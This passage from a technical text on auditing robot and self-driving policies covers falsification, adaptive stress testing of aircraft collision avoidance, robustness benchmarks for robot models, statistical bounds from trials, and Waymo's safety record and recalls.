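A filter also needs a safe action to fall back on. For a factory arm or a slow delivery robot, that action is often to stop. But an aircraft cannot stop in the air, a drone that cuts its motors falls, and a legged robot that freezes mid-stride falls over. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause another collision. The fallback can also do harm when the state estimate is wrong. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, misjudged the type of collision, and then tried to pull over, dragging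 the pedestrian about 20 feet.

When the filter intervenes often, it can create new problems because the policy was trained without it, and each correction may take the robot to states that were rare in training. If the policy keeps steering the robot towards a goal behind an obstacle and the filter keeps steering it back, the robot can stand in front of the obstacle indefinitely, breaking no safety rule but never finishing the task. Training the policy with the filter in place can reduce such conflicts, but an auditor still has to test the two together to learn whether the machine does its job.

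## Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation can test a policy of any size, including the vision-language-action models and driving networks that are too large for proofs, because the tester only has to run the policy, not analyse it. The tester picks a scenario, runs the policy on a simulated machine, and checks the recorded run against the specification. Nobody can run every scenario, so the result depends heavily on how the tester chooses which scenarios to run.

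### Turning a requirement into a score

Random scenarios rarely make a good policy fail. Falsification steers each new run towards a violation, using a numerical score rather than just a pass or fail verdict. Signal Temporal Logic provides this score, which Manganaris and colleagues call robustness. A basic condition compares a quantity with a threshold, and its score is the difference between the two. For "the gap is at least 5 metres", the score is the gap in metres minus 5. "Always" takes the lowest score in the run, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two scores. A negative overall score means a violation.

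Consider again the car that holds its speed until the gap falls below 30 metres and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The requirement is that the gap always stays at 5 metres or more, so the score is the smallest gap in the run minus 5. An optimiser may vary the closing speed v and the rate a at which the front car brakes once the gap reaches 30 metres. The closing speed then falls by 5 − a every second, which gives

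score = 30 − v²/(2(5 − a)) − 5.

The optimiser doesn't know this formula and sees only the score of each run:

| Run | Closing speed (m/s) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Smallest gap (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 15.6 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 13 | 2 | 1.8 | −3.2 |

The first three runs all pass, so pass/fail results alone would give a tester no reason to search in one direction over another. The falling score leads the optimiser to a violation in the fourth run.

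This works when near misses surround the failure. Suppose instead that the car's camera network fails to detect the car ahead only when the sun is between 3 and 4 degrees above the horizon. At 2 and 5 degrees the car brakes normally and scores as well as it does at noon, so the scores give the optimiser no direction and it finds the failure only by luck. Mixed units can also skew the search. If a specification combines a gap in metres with a speed limit in metres per second, the same condition may always produce the lower score, and the search then ignores the other.

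### Looking for the likeliest failure

Some failures reveal little about a policy, such as a crash with an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for any controller to avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most probable run that ends in failure. The tester supplies a probability model for everything the policy doesn't control, such as gusts, sensor noise and other drivers. A reinforcement learner then chooses these disturbances step by step. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so less likely disturbances earn less reward. At the end of the run, it receives a bonus for a failure or a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed one.

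The team applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The version they tested advises pilots to climb or descend. They received it as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how the search picks seeds for the simulator's random number generators instead of directly controlling every part of such a complicated simulator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising one and vary what follows.

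In the simulations, sensors were perfect and pilots followed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. A failure was defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, while plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot was below the other aircraft when following the advisory to climb.

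With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 situations. In several, each aircraft had received contradictory coordination messages from the other two, and all three were told to hold the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of this flaw, which comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs. The team chose starting situations that were likely to end badly, and the search then made them worse, so neither 18% nor 25% is an accident rate.

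A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one fails. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots needless alarms but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. An auditor can run the same comparison after a software update to look for failures that the old version did not have.

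### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Knowing the likeliest failure does not tell an auditor how often the system fails. The plain method is to draw N scenarios from the probability model and count failures. If the true failure probability is p, about Np runs fail, give or take √(Np), so the relative error is roughly

1/√(Np).

Estimating a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10% takes N = 10⁸ runs, which yield about 100 failures. If each run takes a minute of computing, that is 190 years on one processor. Smaller errors require many more runs. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that even a one-in-a-thousand event needs 10⁷ runs for an error of 1%.

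Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous conditions more common and then correcting for the change. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution q instead of the true distribution p, and weights each failure x by p(x)/q(x).

Suppose a car crashes only when the front car brakes hard, the road is icy and the camera reacts late. These events are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 100, so all three occur together once in a million runs. If the tester raises each probability to 1 in 2, one run in eight ends in a crash, and each crash counts as (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 of a crash. The average per run is still one in a million, but 700 runs are enough to estimate it with an error of 10%.

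The saving depends on knowing what causes the failures. If the car also crashes twice in a million runs because of low sun, and the tester has left the sun at its natural frequency, 700 runs will almost certainly contain no such crash. The estimate will be one in a million instead of the true three, and the calculated error will still be about 10%. The best possible q would produce only failures, in their natural proportions, but writing it down requires the knowledge the test is meant to provide. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a common approximation, which concentrates the samples around the most likely failures in each dangerous region. Adaptive stress testing is one way to look for those failures.

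Long runs cause another difficulty, because the weights of successive decisions multiply. Suppose the tester also alters 100 decisions by other drivers that don't affect the crash, and each multiplies the weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The number of runs needed then rises by a factor of 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion, which eliminates the gain.

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the simulated cars around the test vehicle to behave dangerously only at critical moments and naturally the rest of the time. This made the evaluation 10³ to 10⁵ times faster than testing in natural traffic, which would bring the 10⁸ runs down to between 1,000 and 100,000. The team also tested a real automated car on tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles.

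These methods don't correct errors in p. If icy roads, hard braking and late detection each occur twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is eight in a million, and more runs only narrow the estimate around the wrong value.

### Rewording the instruction

Nobody has a probability model of what people will say to a household robot or how they will arrange their kitchens. So testers of robot models mostly change one thing deliberately and measure how much the success rate falls.

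Red-teaming automates the search for instructions that a robot fails to carry out. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model receives a picture of the scene and a short task name, such as "open drawer", and writes several instructions for that task. The robot's policy is run on each one in simulation. The instructions that failed are added to the prompt as examples for the next round, and the method keeps the most varied of five candidate sets. With these instructions, one policy's success rate fell from 90% to 53% on one benchmark and from 79% to 3% on another. Many of the instructions also caused failures in a second policy that was not used in the search.

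The success of newer models can still depend on single words. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 succeeded in every run when told to "switch on the stove" but in only 2% of runs when told to "switch on the hot plate". For a stove task in the same set, "fire up the stove" worked every time, but the plainer "turn on the stove" worked in only 6% of runs. They compared 426 pairs of phrases without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. The 98-point difference is too large to be due to chance with 50 runs per phrase.

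Other tests seem to show the opposite. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction with random letters, and the robot still carried out the original task. It also reached for a bottle they had removed. Watts and Cui offer a way to reconcile these results. Convoluted wording cut π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on tasks from its final training stage, but made no measurable difference on other tasks, where the model succeeded about half the time. The model may rely on language only where its training made language useful. An auditor who finds that rewording doesn't reduce success should therefore also try an instruction for a different task.

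### Changing the scene and the robot

The LIBERO tasks are a poor test of robustness by themselves, because the standard evaluation repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in where the objects start. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven factors, one at a time, for ten models that succeeded in 77% to 98% of the original tasks. The final benchmark has 10,030 variants. *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) each report results for a newer model on it, though the set of variants differs slightly from the one behind the ten-model averages:

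| Factor changed | Average drop, ten models of Fei and colleagues | Drop, ABot-M0 in *RoboSeed* | Drop, *ΔWAM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 points | 31 | 37 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 36 | 2 |
| Image noise | 40 | – | – |
| Object layout | 30 | 18 | 40 |
| Lighting | 30 | 2 | 11 |
| Instruction | 25 | 13 | 7 |
| Background | 23 | 3 | – |

The newer models are much more robust overall, but each still has a large weakness, and the weaknesses differ. ΔWAM's score barely changes when the starting pose changes but drops 40 points when objects move. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models averaged 58% under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot. An average over all factors would hide these weaknesses, so a buyer whose robot has a fixed camera and a cluttered table needs the separate figures.

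Fei and colleagues also investigated why changes in lighting affected some models so little. When they blacked out the main camera, three models could still use the camera on the robot's wrist to succeed in 43% to 67% of runs. The wrist camera views the object from close up, where changes in room lighting matter less.

LIBERO-PRO makes harsher changes, such as swapping the positions of objects or changing the task in a familiar scene. According to *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), π0.5 succeeds 96% of the time when objects look different, but only 21% when their positions are swapped and under 1% when the task changes. The paper's new reasoning model reaches 57% on both of the harder tests but only 60% on restyled objects, so replacing π0.5 with it would introduce a new weakness.

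Results also depend on how large the change is. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang et al., 2026) kept the tasks the same but changed the robot's hardware and setup in 11 ways, such as a bumped camera, worn gripper pads or a controller running at the wrong rate. Average success was 93% with no fault, 91% at the mildest of five severity levels, 77% at the middle level and 51% at the highest. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested seven models under 22 disturbances at three strengths, and overall success fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Under motion blur, one model kept 61% of its normal success at the mild setting and 2% at the strong one, so a report that the model "was tested with motion blur" is ambiguous unless it gives the strength.

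The two benchmarks give different results for what looks like the same fault. Chen and colleagues found that noise in the reported position of the robot's hand reduced every model's success by about half or more. Cui and colleagues found almost no effect, although both studies tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. In their test, the noise reached only the policy, while the arm's controller still had the true position. When they gave the controller the noisy position, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one set of tasks fell from 96% to 47%. The studies may differ in the size of the noise or in how they apply it. An auditor can't rely on the name of a disturbance and has to check how the test produces it.

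### Combinations and coverage

Changes in the real world often happen together. A robot moved to another room has different lighting, a different table and a slightly different camera angle. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on one model, with 2,000 runs for each pair. If the effects were independent, a change that leaves 80% of the normal success rate and another that leaves 70% would together leave 56%. The model consistently did worse under paired changes than this multiplication predicts.

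*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models under combinations of up to eight changes. With two changes, both to the robot's control, the models kept on average 16.5% of their normal performance. With four changes from two categories they kept 8.5%, and with eight from three categories 2.9%. These are close to worst cases, because the team had selected combinations that severely damaged two reference models' performance. The results show that such combinations exist, but can't be used to predict performance in an ordinary room.

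The number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. Suppose a catalogue lists 20 factors with five values each:

| What the tester wants to cover | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Every value of every factor | 100 |
| Every pair of values from two factors | 4,750 |
| Every triple of values from three factors | 142,500 |
| Every full combination | about 10¹⁴ |

Each run sets all 20 factors and so covers 190 pairs of values. A few dozen carefully chosen runs can therefore include every pair, and the tester can report 100% pair coverage. Those runs would catch a failure that always occurs when two particular values are combined, but they could easily miss one that needs four values together or occurs in only some runs. The ABot-M0 result in *RoboSeed* likewise comes from a single run per variant, so it covers all 10,030 variants but doesn't show whether the robot would succeed again on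 the same one.

Driving engineers keep similar catalogues of scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, with a range of speeds and distances for each. A coverage percentage is the share of the catalogue that the tests have reached. People write the catalogue, and if they leave out a condition, the percentage does not fall and people have no reason to trust it less. Xiao and colleagues, for example, admitted a factor only if at least two earlier studies had reported it, which excludes arbitrary choices along with anything researchers have not yet thought to study. Before LIBERO-RIG, the main robustness benchmarks for these models had no tests for a miscalibrated arm or a controller running at the wrong rate, so a model could have passed every test in them and still failed on a robot with either fault.

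Developers also use published catalogues for training. Fei and colleagues trained a model on variations like those in their benchmark, and its success rate under camera changes rose from 56% to 93%. When Cui and colleagues tested a model trained this way, it did better than the original under camera changes but about the same when the arm was miscalibrated. Auditors therefore need some tests that a policy's developers have not seen if they want to know how it copes with unexpected conditions.

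### Whether simulated failures are real

A search for low scores will also find those caused by errors in the simulator. If simulated tyres lose their grip too suddenly, for example, an optimiser will soon find crashes that depend on that error. Lee and colleagues checked the aircraft failures they found for such problems. In some, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes, and one suddenly climbed or descended towards the other just before they passed. The team judged these failures to be even rarer in reality than in the model, because real pilots receive an early traffic alert that the simulator left out. In another case, the team could not tell how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

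An auditor can replay individual failures in a second simulator, on a test track or on a real robot. Failures that a simulator misses are much harder to find, because nothing in its output indicates them. All the LIBERO results above come from simulation, and Cui and colleagues add that theirs cover a single type of arm.

Developers often defend a simulator by showing that simulated and physical success rates are correlated across several policies. Such a correlation supports using the simulated rates to rank the policies, but those rates can still be inaccurate. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated runs and in 60%, 50% and 40% of physical ones, the correlation is perfect and every simulated rate is 30 points too high. The correlation also doesn't show that the policies fail for the same reasons in both settings. To rely on a particular simulated failure, an auditor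 needs a comparison of individual simulated and physical runs from matching starting positions.

These checks are more important for learned video simulators, which are networks that predict the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's action. Nobody has to model the scene by hand, and the images can look more realistic than ordinary computer graphics, but the simulators have no equations of motion that an engineer could inspect. If nearly all the grasps in the training recordings succeeded, the network may show a successful grasp where a real object would slip. Its errors are then most likely in the unusual situations that a search for failures tries to reach. As with the learned camera models used in proofs, a comparison with reality covers only the situations that somebody tried.

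ISO/PAS 34506, announced in November 2026, gives testers of automated vehicles a common procedure for judging a simulator. It is the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for these vehicles, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. It covers how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how the tester uses it. The intended use matters because a simulator that predicts braking distances accurately may still be useless for testing a camera network at dusk. A representative of Wayve, which develops driving software and contributed to the standard, hoped that later work would extend it to the latest simulation methods.

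### What an unsuccessful search is worth

One confirmed failure disproves the claim that a policy never fails under the stated conditions, but testing the claim that failures are rarer than one in a million requires estimating how often they occur.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, the search by Lee and colleagues returned no near collision, and they write that either none was reachable or the search missed it. Their method is guaranteed to find the best answer if it runs forever, but that guarantee doesn't cover a search that stops after 2,000 attempts. The number of failures it found was still rising as they gave it more time. Random testing can also miss a lot, as the ACAS Xu simulations showed.

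When a search finds no failures, an auditor can draw a conclusion only if there is reason to believe the search would have found a failure had one existed. For black-box queries, random sampling or a Lipschitz constant could supply that reason. An optimiser usually has neither, but the auditor can plant faults in copies of the policy and count how many the search detects. If it finds 18 of 20, it is probably good at finding faults of that kind. However, the planted faults are again ones that somebody thought of, and a search that detects late braking every time may never find the one sun angle at which glare blocks the camera's view.

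## Trials and operating records as statistical evidence

An auditor who draws trials at random from the conditions the machine will face, instead of searching for failures, can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate even if no trial fails.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of all runs. If the runs are independent, n of them all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

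(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A policy that fails more often than this would produce a clean record less than one time in 20. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n. With 300 clean runs the limit is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

The formula does not include the number of inputs, so the limit is the same for a cruise controller with two inputs and for a vision-language-action model that reads a million pixels. Random trials only have to estimate one number, the share of runs that fail, whereas a grid has to come close to every possible input. In the same way, a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a small one.

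The limit applies only to the average over the sampled conditions. Suppose a robot always fails when low sun shines into its camera, which happens in one run out of 200. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, and the probability that 300 runs in a row all succeed is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. The auditor would then correctly report a failure rate below 1% for a robot that fails every time in low sun. A 1% limit for low sun alone takes 300 runs in low sun. A separate limit for each of the 10¹⁴ combinations in the earlier catalogue of 20 factors would take 3 × 10¹⁶ runs, so the number of runs again grows exponentially with the number of factors.

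### An exact interval for a robot

Most robots fail some of their trials, so the auditor needs both a lower and an upper limit on the failure rate. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) let general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

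The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains the success rates reasonably compatible with the observed 61 successes. If the true rate were 50.7%, the chance of 61 or more successes would be 2.5%. If it were 70.6%, the chance of 61 or fewer would also be 2.5%. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 51% to 71%. Four times as many episodes with the same share of successes would halve its width, giving an interval of about 56% to 66%.

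This interval describes the average over the same ten tasks in the same simulator. The sample is only ten tasks for estimating how the model would do at household work in general, however many episodes each task gets. Results for single tasks are also much less certain. Six successes in ten attempts give an interval from 26% to 88%.

### Comparing two robot policies

Trials on real robots are slow, and samples are often small. *SHAPE* (2026), which trains robot hands on recordings of people, uses a relatively careful protocol. It runs each policy 20 times per task and, for one set of three tasks, reports exact confidence intervals over the 60 trials. Even with 60 trials, a success rate of 50% has a confidence interval of 37% to 63%.

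*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise. The exact 95% intervals for 12 and 14 successes are 36% to 81% and 46% to 88%, which overlap for most of their range. A tester needs about 350 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

Testers can also bias a comparison without meaning to. Someone who knows which policy is running may place the cup where that policy grasps best, and a gripper that wears out during the day penalises whichever policy runs last. To guard against these biases, testers can randomise the order of trials and hide each policy's identity from the person who runs and scores them. RoboArena, a testing network of seven institutions, uses double-blind comparisons between pairs of policies and has collected thousands of runs. But *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*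 (2026), a review of robot hands, criticises RoboArena for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

#### Stopping early

A tester who checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as the difference looks significant will often find a difference that isn't there. With ten evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false finding rises to about 19%. Sequential tests let the tester stop at any time without raising that chance above 5%.

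A simple version works like a series of bets. The tester runs both policies from the same starting positions and ignores the pairs in which both succeed or both fail. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the new policy in each remaining pair, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the policies are equally good, each bet is a fair coin toss, so the stake doesn't grow on average and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the tester can stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the new policy is better. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26, and with one loss it takes ten wins.

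*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. The extended test needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a difference that took 80 trials to establish with pass/fail results and 18 with graded scores. *AnyRank* (2026) applies sequential testing to rankings of several policies.

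These savings help a developer choose between policies, but they are less useful to an auditor concerned about rare accidents. A graded score measures progress through the task, so a robot that completes nine steps out of ten can score well even if it then drops a knife on someone's foot.

#### Trials that are not independent

All these methods depend on knowing which observations are independent. In the simulated factory of *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a robot does one job after another without a reset, so a part it drops early can spoil several later jobs. The paper therefore recommends treating each run as one observation, or allowing for the dependence between jobs. If a robot does 50 jobs in each of 20 runs, the 1,000 jobs may be equivalent to only 20 independent observations. *Physical AI* adds that trials can also be dependent when they share an operator or a laboratory, and suggests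 that adding sites can be more useful than adding training runs.

#### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to give a valid confidence interval for a policy's real-world performance using a simulator that may be wrong. The standard method is to measure the simulator's error on a few matched pairs of real and simulated trials, then subtract that error from the simulator's estimate.

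Suppose a policy succeeds in 78% of 10,000 simulated runs. The tester then recreates 100 randomly chosen simulated scenes with the real robot. The outcomes agree in 90 of them, and in the other ten the simulated robot succeeds and the real one fails. Subtracting this 10-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 68%, with a margin of about 6 percentage points. The 100 real trials alone would give a margin of about 9 points, and matching the smaller margin without the simulator would take about 230 real trials. If simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, the correction would be so noisy that the simulator would add nothing. The method also requires the simulated scenes to have the same mix of conditions as real use, and it gives little information about failures too rare to appear in 100 real trials.

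### How many miles for a human-level death rate

Fatal crashes are so rare that the 3/n rule demands enormous samples. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure and C is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles is

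n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R).

With C = 95% and R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, this gives 275 million miles, or 3 divided by the death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during those miles would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles for more informative claims, all at 95% confidence:

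| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a record with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

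They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. Since then, a commercial fleet has driven almost the distance in the first cell of the table, but with passengers on public roads, and a record like that exists only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

### The driverless record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It does not report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. For more frequent outcomes, the differences from human drivers are large:

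| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are based on the crash counts that these rates imply (about 3, 182 and 80) and assume that the human benchmark is known exactly. The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22.

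The averages also don't show how results differ by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. For rear-end collisions, the figures are 88 and 169.

#### The human benchmark and its critics

The human figures come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo excludes freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the number of human injury crashes to account for the about 32% that people don't report. Without this last adjustment, the injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%.

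Critics object that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a driverless car can beat it without matching a sober driver in a new car. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to measure the effect on traffic as it is. It also points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The benchmark still doesn't adjust for time of day, and Waymo's cars drive some of their miles with nobody inside who could be hurt.

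The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers went through the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Random variation in the count alone gives an interval of roughly 59% to 75% for that reduction. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

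The results varied more by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different periods and use different benchmarks, but they show how much a local figure depends on those choices. The IIHS researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

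None of these objections is large enough to explain a reduction of about 80% in injury crashes. The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars, on the surface streets where they have driven, injure people less often per mile than the average human driver.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation has much stricter targets. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the rate of road deaths with human drivers is about one in 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times the aviation limit.

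In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991; journal version 1993) calculated how long testing to this level of reliability would take. Their example system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

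Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten testing enough, because frequent faults appear early and the remaining ones are rare and slow to find. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that 17 bugs would have to be removed before it reached 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even if the program processed only one input a minute in service and the tests ran 1,000 times faster. Littlewood and Strigini also show diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

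Redundancy reduces the testing needed to show a very low failure rate only if testers can assume that the programs fail independently. If three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails on one input in a million, independent failures would defeat the vote only about once in 10⁸ hours at one input per second. But different programmers can make the same mistake, and showing that two versions rarely fail together takes as much testing as showing the same low failure rate for a single program. Neural networks trained on the same data raise the same problem.

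#### Starting from prior evidence

Auditors usually have some evidence before trials begin, such as a proof about part of the system, simulation results or a long record for a similar product. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the results of new trials. In 2020, Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues applied a deliberately cautious version of this reasoning to autonomous vehicles.

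Suppose an auditor is 90% sure in advance that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The cautious assumption about the other 10% is that the rate is just above the human one, because clean miles take longest to rule that out. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are at least

9 × e^(0.9 × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × n).

An auditor who starts out 90% sure reaches odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. One who starts out only 10% sure would need about 524 million. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, but someone has to justify the 90%.

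For the aircraft target, the conclusion depends almost entirely on that initial judgement. Ten test units running for a year produce about 88,000 hours, which improve the corresponding odds by less than one part in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to reach these targets.

### When conditions change

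A failure rate from past trials applies to future use only if the same conditions occur in the same proportions. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The software could slow the car and then let it drive into the water. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and came while Waymo was citing a safety record of 170 million driverless miles. The miles driven on dry roads had provided no evidence about how the cars would handle floods.

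An auditor can estimate how reliably cars handle a particular hazard by counting encounters with it instead of miles driven. If cars have met 30 flooded roads and handled all of them correctly, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 10% on the failure rate per flooded road, whatever the total mileage. This method works only for hazards that someone has thought to count.

Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so freeways were another new condition when the company began driverless service on them in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones, and the company suspended freeway service and issued a recall. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On November 5, three cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, and a day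 later another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on November 11. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) quotes the department as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

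Waymo said that the November construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in the crash statistics even if the published figures included freeways. The 95% reduction in serious crashes and the department's finding can both be correct, because the reduction is an average across city streets and the finding concerns a recurring error around road workers.

### When an update replaces the policy

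A trial is evidence about the software version that was tested. Waymo's cars had a long-standing feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how, after this release, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

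The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on September 22. Waymo learned of 12 traffic citations but no collisions, installed a fix in November and recalled all 3,067 vehicles in December. The feature had not changed, so a review limited to the altered code might have missed the problem. The system that drove all the miles before August did not make this error.

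Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because smaller samples would give wider confidence intervals. Suppose a fleet drives 3 million miles a week and each release stays on the road for ten weeks. If one release has no serious crashes in its 30 million miles, the upper confidence limit on its serious crash rate is 0.1 per million miles, about half the human benchmark. Collecting the 275 million miles needed to assess the death rate would take nearly two years, and by then several newer releases would have replaced the one being tested.

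Miles driven before an update still have some value as evidence, because most updates change only part of a system. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. An auditor can treat the earlier record as prior evidence and ask the developer to show that the new release behaves similarly. However, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do unlimited harm. In their view, only a long period of operation without failures can give high confidence that a fix introduced no new fault.

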